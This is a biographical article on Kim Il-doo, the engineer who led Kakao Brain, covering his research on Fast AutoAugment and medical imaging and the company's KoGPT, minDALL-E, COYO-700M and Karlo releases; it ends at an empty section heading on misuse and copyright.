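# Kim Il-doo: from Kakao engineer to head of Kakao Brain and founder of OpenResearch

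## Education, first years at Kakao, and who founded Kakao Brain

Kim Il-doo (김일두, born in 1988) is a South Korean AI engineer. English-language sources also spell his name Kim Il-du, Ildoo Kim and Kim Ildu. He ran Kakao Brain, the AI research subsidiary of the internet company Kakao, from April 2021 to June 2024, and was one of two chief executives in the last year. While he ran it, Kakao Brain released KoGPT, a Korean language model, and Karlo, which generates images from written descriptions. Kim left in June 2024 and founded OpenResearch, an AI search start-up, the following month.

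A language model is an AI system that learns from text to predict text, and so can produce it. KoGPT has billions of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

Kim's career is unusual because Kakao promoted him, at 33, from head of a research team to chief executive of Kakao Brain, one of the best-known AI laboratories in South Korea. In *Team Leader to CEO in April This Year*, a newspaper profile from December 2021, Kang recalled that the news got the Korean IT industry talking, partly because the choice was a surprise and partly because people doubted that Kim could lead. The laboratory had only about 60 employees, but Kakao had staked a good part of its future on the field it worked in. Kang countered the doubts by pointing to Kim's record as an engineer.

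### Education and the years from 2012

Most of what is public about Kim's early life comes from one short notice. On 12 April 2021, the day Kakao Brain announced the appointment, the Asia Economy reporter Buaeri, in *33-Year-Old Young Research Team Leader Appointed as New CEO of Kakao Brain*, listed a bachelor's degree in engineering from Korea University, a master's degree in engineering from Yonsei University, and a job as a software engineer at Kakao from 2012. Buaeri gave neither the branch of engineering nor the years of graduation. (Professors at Korea University and at KAIST, a science and technology university, have the same name in Korean. They are different people, and their degrees and papers are easy to credit to the wrong Kim.)

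In 2012, Kakao was a young company with one very big product, the messaging app KakaoTalk, which it had released in March 2010. By 2023, the app had 48 million users in South Korea, a country of about 52 million people, according to The Asia Business Daily. Kakao merged with Daum, a web portal and search engine company, in 2014, and the combined company expanded into games, payments, banking and taxi-hailing. It is still reorganizing around AI. In August 2026, Kakao filed a plan to move KakaoTalk and its AI business into a new company, Kakao AI, according to Financial News' *Former Minister and Tax Chief Join Kakao AI's First Board* (2026). Kakao has called an extraordinary shareholders' meeting for 17 December, according to Kim Hyun-ah's *Former KTCorporation CTO Oh Seung-pil Joins Kakao AI as Outside Director* (2026).

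Kim's work during his first six years at Kakao is hard to establish. Buaeri wrote only of "various AI-related services". Kang used the same phrase and put the experience at about seven years, slightly longer than the period from 2012 to 2018. Neither reporter named a product. The Asia Business Daily's *'KoGPT' Developer Leaves Kakao*, an account of Kim's 2024 resignation, goes straight from his hiring in 2012 to the research team at Kakao Brain. No other profile of Kim, in Korean or English, seems to cover those years in more detail.

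Kakao had several AI services in those years. The company's own history of the period, *How will the world change with artificial intelligence?*, mentions a flower search on Daum that ran on a convolutional neural network (the type then used for most image work) and a voice search in KakaoMap. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, described a recommendation system named RUBICS, which Kakao applied to news in 2016 and which made the amount of news that readers saw on the first screen five times larger. Each of these would fit the loose description of Kim's job, but only the dates link Kim to them, and that is not enough to conclude that Kim worked on any of them.

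Kim's name is on one piece of early engineering, a personal project called tf-openpose rather than a Kakao product. *Openpose Implementation for Mobile / Embedded*, an undated post on a robotics forum, introduced the program. The original OpenPose, from Carnegie Mellon University, finds the joints of people in a picture and links them into skeletons, and it needed powerful graphics processors to keep up with live video. Kim rewrote it to run without a graphics processor on a laptop or the small computer inside a robot.

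The saving came from replacing the network's ordinary convolutions with a version Kim took from MobileNet, a family of compact networks. An ordinary convolution slides a small window of weights across the image. For example, a layer might take in 256 channels (grids of numbers, each recording a different kind of pattern) and put out 256, using a window three cells by three. Each output channel then needs its own 3 × 3 × 256 weights, so the layer has 589,824 parameters. MobileNet's version splits the job into two steps. The first passes a separate 3 × 3 filter over each input channel, which takes 2,304 parameters. The second mixes the channels at each point of the image, which takes 256 × 256, or 65,536. The total is 67,840, between eight and nine times fewer, and the arithmetic shrinks in the same proportion. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Kim wrote in the post that both speed and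 accuracy still had a long way to go, and asked for volunteers to help.

The attribution to Kim looks reliable, because the program is in the GitHub account ildoonet, whose owner displays Kakao Brain's KoGPT code at the top of the page, and other programmers who built on tf-openpose credited it to Ildoo Kim. Three of the six projects displayed there are likewise unofficial, usable versions of methods that other researchers had published. Kakao Brain under Kim later made a similar point of open release, which meant publishing a model's code or trained parameters for others to download under stated licence terms. The post about tf-openpose has no date, so it is unclear whether Kim wrote the code during the Kakao years before 2018 or after the move to Kakao Brain.

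### How Kakao Brain began

Kakao set up Kakao Brain on 1 February 2017 with 20 billion won, then about 17.4 million dollars. Its first chief executive was Kim Beom-soo, Kakao's founder and board chairman. The investment was about a sixth of Kakao's 2016 operating profit, according to accounts ETNews printed with its report. That was a substantial amount for Kakao, but not on the scale of the American laboratories' spending.

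Kakao Brain was founded after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016, a match Kakao looks back on as a signal flare. At the founding, Kakao's chairman, Kim Beom-soo, wanted to catch up with the global companies. The Asia Business Daily quoted him as saying that their level was "quite high, but it is not beyond our reach".

According to ETNews, Kakao Brain was founded to do AI research and development, run AI businesses, invest in AI technologies, support a community of developers, and find and promote AI experts in South Korea. Lim Ji-hoon, then Kakao's chief executive, told investors on 9 February that the purpose was to contribute to the country's "AI ecosystem". He put off the details until the second quarter, and the plan seems to have been only loosely defined at that stage.

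Teams outside Kakao Brain did most of the work of building AI into Kakao's products. In January 2017 Kakao gathered its AI staff into a task force, and in February, the month Kakao Brain was founded, it formed a separate AI business team out of search engineers. That team's first assignment was a smart speaker, the KakaoMini, and Kakao says it sold the first 15,000 units in nine minutes that November. By May 2019 the product side had grown into an in-house company of 500 people, including the staff of the search engine and of a workplace message board. It became a subsidiary, Kakao Enterprise, in December 2019. Kakao Brain, the research arm, had about 60 employees in 2021.

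According to Kakao's page about the laboratory, its researchers worked on computer vision, speech (including methods that need far less recorded voice) and the understanding of written language, where the goal was a model that could write and converse. The language work later produced KoGPT. The researchers also studied "meta learning", or how a machine can learn to learn. In practice this meant automating choices that engineers usually make by hand when they train a model, which is close to the subject of Kim's best-known papers. The laboratory also ran Brain Cloud, a computing platform meant to get as much research as possible out of a limited number of graphics processors.

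Kim Beom-soo stayed in charge for about a year and a half. Park Seung-ki took over as chief executive in September 2018 and held the post until March 2021. Brian Impact (2024), a charitable foundation that Kim Beom-soo endowed, described Park's career when it made Park its chairperson. Park, born in 1973, joined Kakao's predecessor IWI Lab in 2007, helped to create KakaoTalk there, and later led the team for personnel and company culture. In April 2017, two months after Kakao Brain was founded, Park became its chief operating officer. The laboratory's first two heads therefore both belonged to the generation that had built Kakao. The third, Kim Il-doo, was 15 years younger than Park and had joined Kakao when KakaoTalk was already two years old. After stepping down, Park worked as a business adviser and, for some months in 2022, as interim chief technology officer under Kim Il-doo.

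### Whether Kim was a co-founder

Based on the public record, Kim does not appear to have co-founded Kakao Brain. Searches in Korean and English found no source that calls Kim a founder or founding member, and the available dates also suggest that Kim was not one. The mistake would be easy to make, since Kim became the laboratory's public face and later founded a company.

According to the appointment notice in Buaeri, Kim had been an AI engineer on the deep learning algorithm research team since 2018. The laboratory had opened in February 2017. The notice does not give the month Kim joined, so it could have been anywhere from eleven months to nearly two years after the opening. By then the laboratory was already operating, with a chief executive and a chief operating officer.

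ETNews named only Kim Beom-soo in its report on the founding, which is weaker evidence than it looks. A business paper covering a new subsidiary names the chairman and the funding but would hardly list the engineers. Kakao had also not yet given out the details. If that report were the only evidence, an engineer on the founding staff could easily have gone unmentioned.

Brian Impact wrote that Park took part in establishing Kakao Brain with Kim Beom-soo. This could be discounted a little, since the foundation was praising its own new chairperson and its own timeline has Park on Kakao's staff until March 2017. "Establishing" evidently includes some work done from outside the new company or after its legal formation. Even so, the foundation was crediting someone who held a senior post there within two months. The word would be meaningless if it also covered a researcher who joined in 2018.

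Kim was not credited as a founder of Kakao Brain even when the credit would have helped. When the company presented Kim as chief executive in April 2021, many in the industry thought Kim too young. Calling Kim a founder would have been the obvious reply, but the company cited papers and competition prizes instead. When OpenResearch announced investment in September 2024, KED Global, an English-language Korean business outlet, introduced Kim as the founder of OpenResearch and the former chief executive of Kakao Brain, but not as a founder of Kakao Brain. An omission in one article proves little, but it counts for more when the credit is also missing from the appointment announcement, Kang's profile eight months later and the reporting on the resignation.

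None of this rules out that Kim Il-doo, who was already at Kakao in early 2017, helped plan the laboratory. A company filing or an interview with one of the first employees could show that he did. The shared surname may also have caused confusion, because "Kim, the founder of Kakao Brain" accurately describes Kim Beom-soo.

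## Research at Kakao Brain, 2018 to 2021

Kim was a researcher at Kakao Brain for about three years before becoming its chief executive. The main result of those years was Fast AutoAugment, a 2019 method that quickly finds useful ways to alter a network's training images.

An image classifier with millions of parameters can memorise its training pictures and then do badly on new ones. Data augmentation counters this by adding altered copies of the training examples. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone tilts it or turns up the contrast, so each alteration yields another example that nobody has to collect or label. But the right alterations depend on the data. Mirroring a picture of a dog does no harm, but mirroring a handwritten b turns it into a d. For a long time, engineers chose the alterations through experience and trial and error.

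AutoAugment, which Ekin Cubuk and colleagues published in 2019, automated the choice of alterations. One network generates a set of alterations, and a second network trains on images altered that way. The second network's accuracy on other images is the reward used to train the first to generate better sets. This worked very well, but each set required a training run. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the search took 5,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), even with a small network and a fraction of the images.

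### How Fast AutoAugment searches

*Fast AutoAugment* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) removed the repeated training. It kept AutoAugment's system for describing alterations, which has 16 operations, such as rotating an image, inverting its colours or cutting out a patch. Each operation has a probability of being applied, and most also have a strength. Two operations in a row make a sub-policy, and five sub-policies make a policy. A sub-policy can apply both of its operations, either one or neither. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, an image is left unaltered 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time.

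The search begins by splitting the training images into two parts with the same mix of classes. A network trains on one part without augmentation, though elsewhere in the paper the default alterations stay on at this stage. The program then fixes the network's parameters, applies a candidate policy to the held-out images in the other part, and measures how well the network classifies them. The search looks for the policy T that maximizes R(θ | T(A)), where θ is the network's fixed parameters, A is the held-out images and R is accuracy.

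Lim and colleagues call this density matching, where "density" means the statistical distribution of the images. Comparing two distributions directly for every candidate policy would be impractical, so they used the trained network to judge how similar they were. If the network still recognises the held-out images after a policy has altered them, the altered images probably resemble the ones it learned from, and can stand in for training images that nobody collected.

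Testing a candidate this way only requires running the trained network on the held-out images. Bayesian optimization chooses the candidates, starting with random probabilities and strengths, then concentrating on the regions where earlier candidates did well. The team used five different splits of the data, called folds, and ran two rounds of 200 candidates on each, testing 2,000 candidates in total with five trained networks. The program merged the ten best policies from each round into one list. The team then trained a new network from scratch on the whole training set, with those alterations.

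The shortcut has a weakness because Fast AutoAugment measures how well a network handles alterations it hasn't trained on, while AutoAugment measures whether training on altered images improves the network. A policy that barely changed the images would score well but hardly improve the network. Only experiments could show whether this mattered in practice.

### Search times and error rates

Lim and colleagues compared their method with AutoAugment and with a baseline that used only standard alterations such as random crops and flips. The larger test used ImageNet, a big collection of photographs.

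| | Baseline | AutoAugment | Fast AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: search, GPU hours | none | 5,000 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10: error, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10: error, PyramidNet+ShakeDrop | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet: search, GPU hours | none | 15,000 | 450 |
| ImageNet: error, ResNet-50 | 23.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet: error, ResNet-200 | 21.5% | 20.0% | 19.4% |

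On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment's search took 5,000 GPU hours and the team's algorithm took 3.5, a reduction of about 1,430-fold. The algorithm's real advantage is smaller, because the team timed it on a V100, a newer processor than the P100 used for AutoAugment's figure. But even if the V100 were three times as fast, the reduction would still be more than 470-fold. On ImageNet, the search time fell from 15,000 GPU hours to 450, or about 33-fold, which the difference in processors also overstates.

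Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only slightly lower. For Wide-ResNet-28-10 the difference was a tenth of a percentage point, or ten of the 10,000 test images. The 3.5 hours covered a search with a small network on 4,000 images, and the team then reused the resulting policies on larger networks. They estimated that a search with the full training set and the largest network would take 780 GPU hours. It lowered that network's error only from 1.8% to 1.7%, still above AutoAugment's 1.5%.

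Fast AutoAugment did less well on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. The largest network had an error rate of 11.7% with Fast AutoAugment and 10.7% with AutoAugment, and the team suspected that the search had been too short or that the networks had trained for too long. On ImageNet, however, Fast AutoAugment matched the older method with one network and beat it with the other, so the weakness in the criterion seems to have done little harm.

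### The AutoCV competitions

In the summer of 2019 a Kakao Brain team entered two competitions, AutoCV and AutoCV2. AutoCV was for programs that learn to classify images without human help, and AutoCV2 added video. AutoCV drew 102 teams and AutoCV2 drew 34, according to *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (Liu, Pavao and colleagues, 2022). The organisers ran each program on data its makers had not seen, with one graphics processor and 20 minutes per dataset.

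The scoring also rewarded speed within the 20 minutes. A program could make predictions at any time, and its accuracy t seconds after the start was weighted in proportion to 1/(t + 60), so the first minute carried 23% of the weight, slightly more than the last ten minutes.

The Kakao Brain entry won both competitions. Woonhyuk Baek, Kim and Sungwoong Kim of Kakao Brain described how it worked in *AutoCLINT* (2020), written with Sungbin Lim, who by then was at UNIST, a South Korean university. Their program used a lighter version of Fast AutoAugment, with one fold instead of five and random search instead of Bayesian optimization. It drew three sub-policies at a time from those AutoAugment had already found for CIFAR-10 and tried them on held-out images. It kept the combination only if the network scored better than on the unaltered images. After 100 draws, it used the best five.

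In AutoCV's feedback phase, the entry came first on four of the five datasets and 16th on the aerial photographs. Its AutoCV2 victory was narrower. It placed between second and eighth on each of the five final datasets and won on average rank.

Fast AutoAugment was only partly responsible for the entry's success. Baek and colleagues tested the choices they had made in advance and found that starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a common technique, mattered most. The augmentation search also raised the scores, and they considered it the one feature that set their entry apart. Applying the same alterations at random, without the check on held-out images, was worse than using no augmentation. This is fairly good evidence for the idea behind Fast AutoAugment, although the experiments covered only five public datasets.

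### Later use of the method

Other methods soon overtook Fast AutoAugment. Population Based Augmentation, also from 2019, needed about 5 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and made slightly fewer errors with the largest network. By May 2020, Baek, Kim and their colleagues were writing that the newer RandAugment gave better predictions than its rivals with a much smaller search. The error rates are also too dated to help anyone choose an image classifier today.

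Researchers still use the search procedure for specialised problems. *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to aerial and satellite pictures, in which detectors easily miss small objects. Each alteration copies small objects and pastes them elsewhere in the picture. The search determines whether to copy one object, several or all of them, how often to do so, and how many times to paste. The detector's average precision on small objects, a score out of 1, rose from 0.402 to 0.485, or about 20%.

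Most of that gain came from the copying and pasting itself, which earlier researchers had tuned by hand to reach 0.461. The automated search added the remaining 0.024. Precision on large objects fell slightly, from 0.591 to 0.573.

### The lung scan challenge

Kim's clearest individual result was in medical imaging. The Lung Nodule Database (LNDb) challenge ran from November 2019 to February 2020 and used 294 chest CT scans from a hospital in Porto. Nodules are small growths in the lung, and some are early cancers. In the main challenge, programs had to assign each patient one of four grades of follow-up, ranging from no routine follow-up to another scan or a tissue sample at three months.

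*LNDb Challenge on automatic lung cancer patient management* (Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues, 2020) lists Kim, of Kakao Brain, as the only member of the winning team. His entry was a tuned version of nnU-Net, an existing program that adapts its own settings to three-dimensional medical images. It outlined the lung nodules and classified their texture, and medical guidelines then determined the recommendation for managing the patient. Kim got the best results by averaging the predictions of five trained models over rotated and flipped versions of each scan.

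The score was a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kim's entry scored 0.580 on the test scans, close to the radiologists' average of 0.604. The only other entry in the main challenge's final results, from the Indian company Predible Health, scored 0.464. The difference between the two entries was statistically significant on the training and validation scans but not on the test scans.

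Kim beat only one other finalist, and the test used too few scans to rule out luck. The result doesn't support Kang's claim that it proved AI could solve problems in other industries, but it does show that Kim could build a good medical imaging system alone from existing parts.

### The 2020 NeurIPS paper and the 60-fold claim

Kang also credited Kim with a paper on data augmentation at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, one of the most important in AI, and wrote that it cut the computing time for training more than 60-fold. In December 2020 Buaeri reported, in *Kakao Recognized for 'AI Research Achievements' at 12 Global Conferences*, that Kakao Brain had a single paper at that year's NeurIPS, about data augmentation and written with Younghoon Kim of Sungshin Women's University. This must be *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020), which Kim wrote with Younghoon Kim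 and Sungwoong Kim.

The figure looks wrong, however, because the method does not speed up training. It is a form of test-time augmentation, in which a trained network classifies several altered versions of the same new picture and averages the answers, as Kim's lung scan entry did. Usually, the same few alterations are applied to every picture. Kim and the two co-authors added a small module that predicts, for each picture, how large the network's error would be after each possible alteration. The program then applies only the alterations with the lowest predicted errors. For example, it might brighten a dark photograph or rotate a tilted one. The module adds about 1% to the computation for each prediction.

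*Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation* mentions that nnU-Net averages predictions over 64 versions of an image, which is the closest figure in the paper to "more than 60 times". Using one well-chosen version instead would take roughly a sixty-fourth of the computation, and a reporter or press officer may have turned that into the 60-fold claim. This is a guess, and the saving would be in prediction, not training. Fast AutoAugment did cut computation before training, but by 33-fold on ImageNet and by far more on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't match the claim either. Without better evidence, the 60-fold claim is best left out of accounts of Kim's work.

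### Ten papers, eight awards and Kim's share of them

When Kakao Brain appointed Kim chief executive in April 2021, the notice in Buaeri credited Kim with more than ten papers at international conferences and eight awards in AI competitions, all within three years. Kang repeated both totals, but neither source listed the papers or awards.

Three of the awards are for AutoCV, AutoCV2 and the LNDb main challenge. The conference papers include the two at NeurIPS and one from 2019 on automating the design of networks for three-dimensional medical images, on which Kim was the second of eight authors. The LNDb organisers' journal article also lists Kim, a contestant, among its many authors. The totals may well be accurate, since researchers in a busy laboratory often share many papers, but they are weak evidence of what Kim did personally.

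The author lists give some indication of Kim's role. Fast AutoAugment lists Sungbin Lim and Kim Il-doo as equal contributors, ahead of Taesup Kim, Chiheon Kim and Sungwoong Kim, so it is fair to call Kim Il-doo one of its two main authors but not its sole inventor. He and Younghoon Kim likewise share the main credit for the test-time paper. Sungwoong Kim is listed last on both papers, a position that in this field often belongs to the senior researcher. On the AutoCV paper, Kim Il-doo is listed second, after Baek. The lists don't show who had which idea or wrote which part of the code.

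## Chief executive from 2021: the models released and the case made for releasing them

Kakao Brain announced Kim's promotion to chief executive on 12 April 2021, after Kim had spent three years on research and competitions. Kim called the year "Kakao Brain Season 2". According to Buaeri, this meant more research on core technologies, such as AI with "high cognitive abilities", and new services with a significant effect on society. Kim also wanted the laboratory to have a start-up mindset. Buaeri's report on the announcement included no products or dates, and nothing about publishing models.

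Kang attributed the choice of Kim Il-doo to Kim Beom-soo, Kakao's chairman, and did not name the people who doubted that a young team leader could run the laboratory. By December 2021, Kang thought Kim Il-doo had results to show, chiefly two models that Kakao Brain had published within a month of each other.

### KoGPT

Kim announced the first of these models, KoGPT, at Kakao's developer conference on 16 November 2021. *Kakao Brain Unveils Korean Super Large AI Language Model 'KoGPT'* (Kang, 2021) described it as a Korean-language version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had 6 billion parameters, and Kakao Brain had trained it on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Korean text. It could judge whether a film review was favourable or summarise a long passage in one line. Users could set such a task by giving the model a few solved examples, without retraining it.

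Six billion parameters was small even then. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and HyperCLOVA, which Kakao's rival Naver had unveiled in May, had 204 billion. Kang wrote that Naver was a step ahead in *Naver and Kakao Launch Full-Scale Competition in Mega AI Technology*.

KoGPT did well for its size. *KakaoBrain project KoGPT*, the technical notes Kakao Brain published with the model, compared it with versions of Naver's HyperCLOVA that had up to 82 billion parameters. KoGPT classified 87.8% of film reviews correctly, against 83.8% for the HyperCLOVA version nearest its size and 88.2% for the largest. It beat the largest version at sorting news headlines by topic, scoring 78.0 against 72.7. Kakao Brain seems to have copied the HyperCLOVA scores from Naver's paper, so some of the gap could come from differences in how the two companies ran the tests. Kakao Brain later deleted a second set of results,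 for models that had extra training on each task, because it could not confirm how the competing scores were produced.

Kakao Brain published KoGPT's code under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. It published the trained parameters, which are the costly part, under a much stricter Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0) that forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. A university could train KoGPT further on medical notes, for example, but could not share the altered model with a hospital.

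At the conference, Kim spoke of increasing KoGPT's size and performance 100-fold. Kakao Brain also intended to publish English and Japanese models and prepare others for Vietnamese and Malay. Kang reported that by December the laboratory had enlarged KoGPT to 30 billion parameters, using Google's specialised AI chips. That was five times the original size, but a twentieth of the 600 billion that a 100-fold increase would have required. The release notes list only the version with 6 billion parameters, so the larger one seems to have stayed inside the company.

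Kim also had an idea for a model that outsiders would help build and partly own. People would contribute computing power or useful data, a blockchain would record their contributions, and "those who contribute will hold a portion of the model's shares", Kim told Kang. The owners would receive fees in proportion to their shares whenever someone used the model. This would have gone well beyond open release, which lets outsiders use a model but gives them no stake in it. There is no sign that Kakao Brain ever built it.

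### minDALL-E and RQ-Transformer

On 15 December 2021 Kakao Brain published minDALL-E, its first public model for making images from text, with 1.3 billion parameters. Buaeri's *Kakao AI Unveils Massive Model That Writes and Draws* described it as a smaller version of OpenAI's DALL-E and gave "Draw a chair made of banana peels" as a typical request.

Models of this type use two networks. One compresses an image into a grid of codes from a fixed list. The other learns from captioned images to predict those codes one after another from the caption, and the first network then turns the predicted codes back into a picture. In *minDALL-E on Conceptual Captions*, Saehoon Kim, Sanghun Cho and colleagues (2021) trained the model on 14 million image-text pairs from public collections of web pictures. They published the code under Apache 2.0 and the second network's parameters under a non-commercial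 licence that, unlike KoGPT's, lets people share altered versions if they keep the same terms.

Kim Il-doo is listed first among KoGPT's four authors but is not one of minDALL-E's five. His role in the image models seems to have been to back and announce them as chief executive. In the minDALL-E announcement, he said that Kakao Brain would release various very large models one after another.

RQ-Transformer followed in late March 2022, with 3.9 billion parameters and 30 million training pairs. According to Kakao Brain (2022), it produced images twice as fast as minDALL-E. "RQ" stands for residual quantization, in which several codes describe each patch of the image. The first code gives a rough version, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. The grid of patches can then be coarser, so the model has fewer positions to predict. Kim called the model the start of a journey to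 a future in which "humans and computers can communicate freely".

### The dataset of two billion pairs

At a press conference on 20 December 2021, Kim said Kakao Brain had put together 2 billion image-text pairs, compared with 1.8 billion at Google and 1 billion at OpenAI. Kim promised that the company would publish the world's largest dataset of this kind along with a model, and that part of the model would come out in January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year to Unveil the World's Largest Multimodal AI*. But according to the same article, Kim also said the company was only considering a partial release of the data.

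In 2022 the company made a partial release, COYO-700M, which has 747 million image-caption pairs, or about 37% of the figure Kim gave. According to Kakao Brain's *Dataset Card for COYO-700M*, the team collected about 10 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept only English text. Filters removed tiny images, duplicates, captions of one or two words and probable pornography, leaving about 7% of the pairs. The published files contain the captions and the web addresses of the images, but not the images themselves, under a licence (CC BY 4.0) that permits commercial use with credit.

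COYO-700M was less than half the size of Google's collection of 1.8 billion image-text pairs, but it was still useful. Kakao Brain rebuilt ALIGN, a Google model that matches pictures with descriptions, and trained it on COYO-700M. Minwoo Byeon, one of the dataset's makers, reported the results in a company talk in December 2022 (Byeon's *초거대모델 학습을 위한 이미지-텍스트 데이터셋*, or "Image-text dataset for training very large models"). Kakao Brain's version classified 68.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly without any training on ImageNet's labels, compared with 69.3% for Google's original. On one test of finding the right caption for a picture, it scored 61.2% and the original scored 55.4%.

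Byeon's slides also list OpenAI's two known collections at 400 million and 250 million pairs, which doesn't match the 1 billion Kim had mentioned. It is unclear whether the model promised for January 2022 came out on time. By April the company was listing "CLIP/ALIGN" among its models, which may be the one Kim meant.

### Karlo

Kakao Brain selected 100 million of the COYO pairs to help train Karlo 1.0, which it released on 1 December 2022. The Asia Economy reporter Yuri Choi put the total training data at 120 million pairs. Kakao Brain's *Karlo-v1.0.alpha on COYO-100M and CC15M* gives 115 million, with the other 15 million coming from the same kind of public collections as minDALL-E's data.

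Karlo followed the design of OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The first network takes the written description and predicts a list of numbers that summarises a matching picture. The second turns random noise into an image 64 pixels across that fits the summary, and the third enlarges it to 256 pixels in seven steps. The three networks together have about 3.3 billion parameters.

Kakao Brain released the code and parameters on much looser terms than before, under CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the licence used for the image model Stable Diffusion. The licence permits commercial use but prohibits certain harmful uses, such as exploiting children or spreading falsehoods to hurt someone. Anyone who passes the model on must apply the same prohibitions to those who receive it.

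Even so, Kakao Brain had a better version of Karlo than the 1.0 it released. It was trained on more data and, according to the release notes, available through the company's app, B^ DISCOVER. Saehoon Kim announced Karlo 2.0 in July 2023 and Karlo 2.1 in February 2024, both times directing readers to Kakao's developer site without mentioning a download. Kakao had handled KoGPT similarly, opening an API in October 2022 that let other companies' programs send Korean text to the model and get a reply (Kakao, 2022). An API is easier to use than a downloaded model, but the company keeps control of the parameters.

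### Health care and education

At the December 2021 press conference, Kim said Kakao Brain would apply its AI to health care and education, which he called "high value-added sectors". Most of the effort went to health care. That month the company invested 5 billion won, a little over 4 million dollars, in Galux, a start-up that designs drugs with AI. English translations, including The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain Invests 5 Billion KRW in AI Drug Development Company 'Galaxy'*, misname it. Kim said the aim was to apply Kakao Brain's experience with large models to drug development.

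In July 2022 the two companies agreed to spend five years jointly researching how to design antibodies and testing the designs in experiments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain-Galax Collaborate to Conquer Intractable Diseases*. The research was due to run until 2027, long after Kim's departure. In October 2022 Kim Kwang-seop, the chief technology officer, said that cutting drug development from ten years to five would be a tremendous innovation, as Kang reported in *Kim Kwangseop, CTO of Kakao Brain, "AI Model Competition Intensifies"*. Five months later, a colleague was aiming to cut it to two to three years.

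The chest X-ray project got further. Kim Kwang-seop explained that if a model can make a picture from text, another can write text about a picture. The model would draft a report on each X-ray for a radiologist to check, which would save time while radiologists were scarce. In December 2022 the company was planning a research service for the first half of 2023, according to Choi in *'AI Reads X-rays'... Kakao Challenges Medical Artificial Intelligence*. It also hoped to get licences to sell the system in South Korea and Europe in the first half of 2024, KED Global reported in *Kakao Brain to unveil AI chest X-ray diagnosis service next year* (2022).

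Kakao Brain opened the service, KARA-CXR, in January 2024 for research use only (Kakao Brain, 2024). Twenty specialists in chest imaging later tried it on 60 cases for a position statement by the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*. They thought such tools could improve efficiency and ease staff shortages, but were still unsure of their accuracy, reliability and clinical usefulness. In August 2024, after Kim Il-doo had left, Saehoon Kim co-founded Soombit.ai to develop a similar system.

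In 2021 Kakao Brain was considering AI that would help people learn languages and programming, but it seems never to have released such a product. In January 2024 the company was still describing education as a possible use for a new model, Honeybee.

### The March 2023 briefing and what came of its plans

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and on 2 March 2023 Kakao Brain held a 90-minute online briefing about its plans. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain "Focusing on Image Generation AI Models and AI Healthcare"*, Kim introduced Kakao Brain as an "ultra-large generative AI company" and said its tasks for the year were new Karlo products, an AI diagnostic service, and language model and chatbot technology. Baek Byung-yeul (2023) wrote in The Korea Times that the new KoGPT would be based on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published that model, so this probably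 meant that KoGPT would use similar methods.

| Plan | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded KoGPT | First half of 2023 | Still unreleased in January 2024 |
| New version of Karlo | 2023, later May 2023 | Karlo 2.0 in July 2023 |
| Karlo 100X, a support programme for start-ups | First half of 2023 | No results on record |
| Research demonstration of draft X-ray reports | 2023 | January 2024 |

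KoGPT was the most serious failure, because Kakao's competitors were building chatbots. In May 2023 Kakao's chief executive, Hong Eun-taek, moved KoGPT 2.0 to the second half of the year, according to KED Global's *Kakao to unveil upgraded Korean language chatbot KoGPT in H2* (2023). In August Hong promised several models, ranging from 6 to 65 billion parameters, after October, as Daum News reported in *Kakao to unveil super-giant AI model later this year*. Kim Il-doo had shared the job of running Kakao Brain since June with a second chief executive, Kim Byung-hak, whose appointment Baek reported in *Kakao's AI arm appoints new CEO* (2023).

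The models had still not appeared in January 2024, by which time Naver and LG had both released theirs. That month, Kakao Brain published the code for Honeybee, an add-on that lets a language model take in pictures as well as text. Kim said the company was considering using it in various services, according to Daum News' *Kakao's open-source AI model can interpret both words and pictures*. The same report said the delays came amid turmoil at Kakao, so Kim may not have been their main cause.

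### Kim's reasons for releasing models

Kim argued most fully for open release with KoGPT, telling the developer conference that models like GPT need "high-level resources and investment" and that publishing one would make the technology more accessible to universities and start-ups.

The argument about cost is good, because training KoGPT required expensive equipment but running it required only a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory, or 16 for a compact version that stores each parameter in two bytes instead of four. An outside media art group trained KoGPT on more than 3,000 poems and published a collection of its output in August 2022. But the argument was weak for start-ups, because the licence did not let them use the downloaded model commercially. Karlo 1.0, released a year after KoGPT, was the first of these models that a start-up could freely build into a product.

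Kim later gave more general reasons. At the December 2021 press conference, Kim said the aim of publishing some of the image-text data was to contribute to the AI industry as a whole. For Karlo, Kim's stated aim was to speed up "the development of the AI ecosystem" by releasing world-class models. Kim did not explain in either case what Kakao Brain would gain from giving away costly work. One likely benefit was partnerships, since the notes for KoGPT, minDALL-E and COYO-700M all include an invitation for institutions to get in touch about cooperating.

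At the March 2023 briefing, Kim reportedly spoke of using AI to lead people to better lives and of continuing to ask "unthinkable questions", a company slogan. Kim's reported remarks do not mention open release. A colleague, Kim Jae-in, talked about developing the wider ecosystem, now through a programme to select and support start-ups that used Karlo.

### Misuse, bias and copyright

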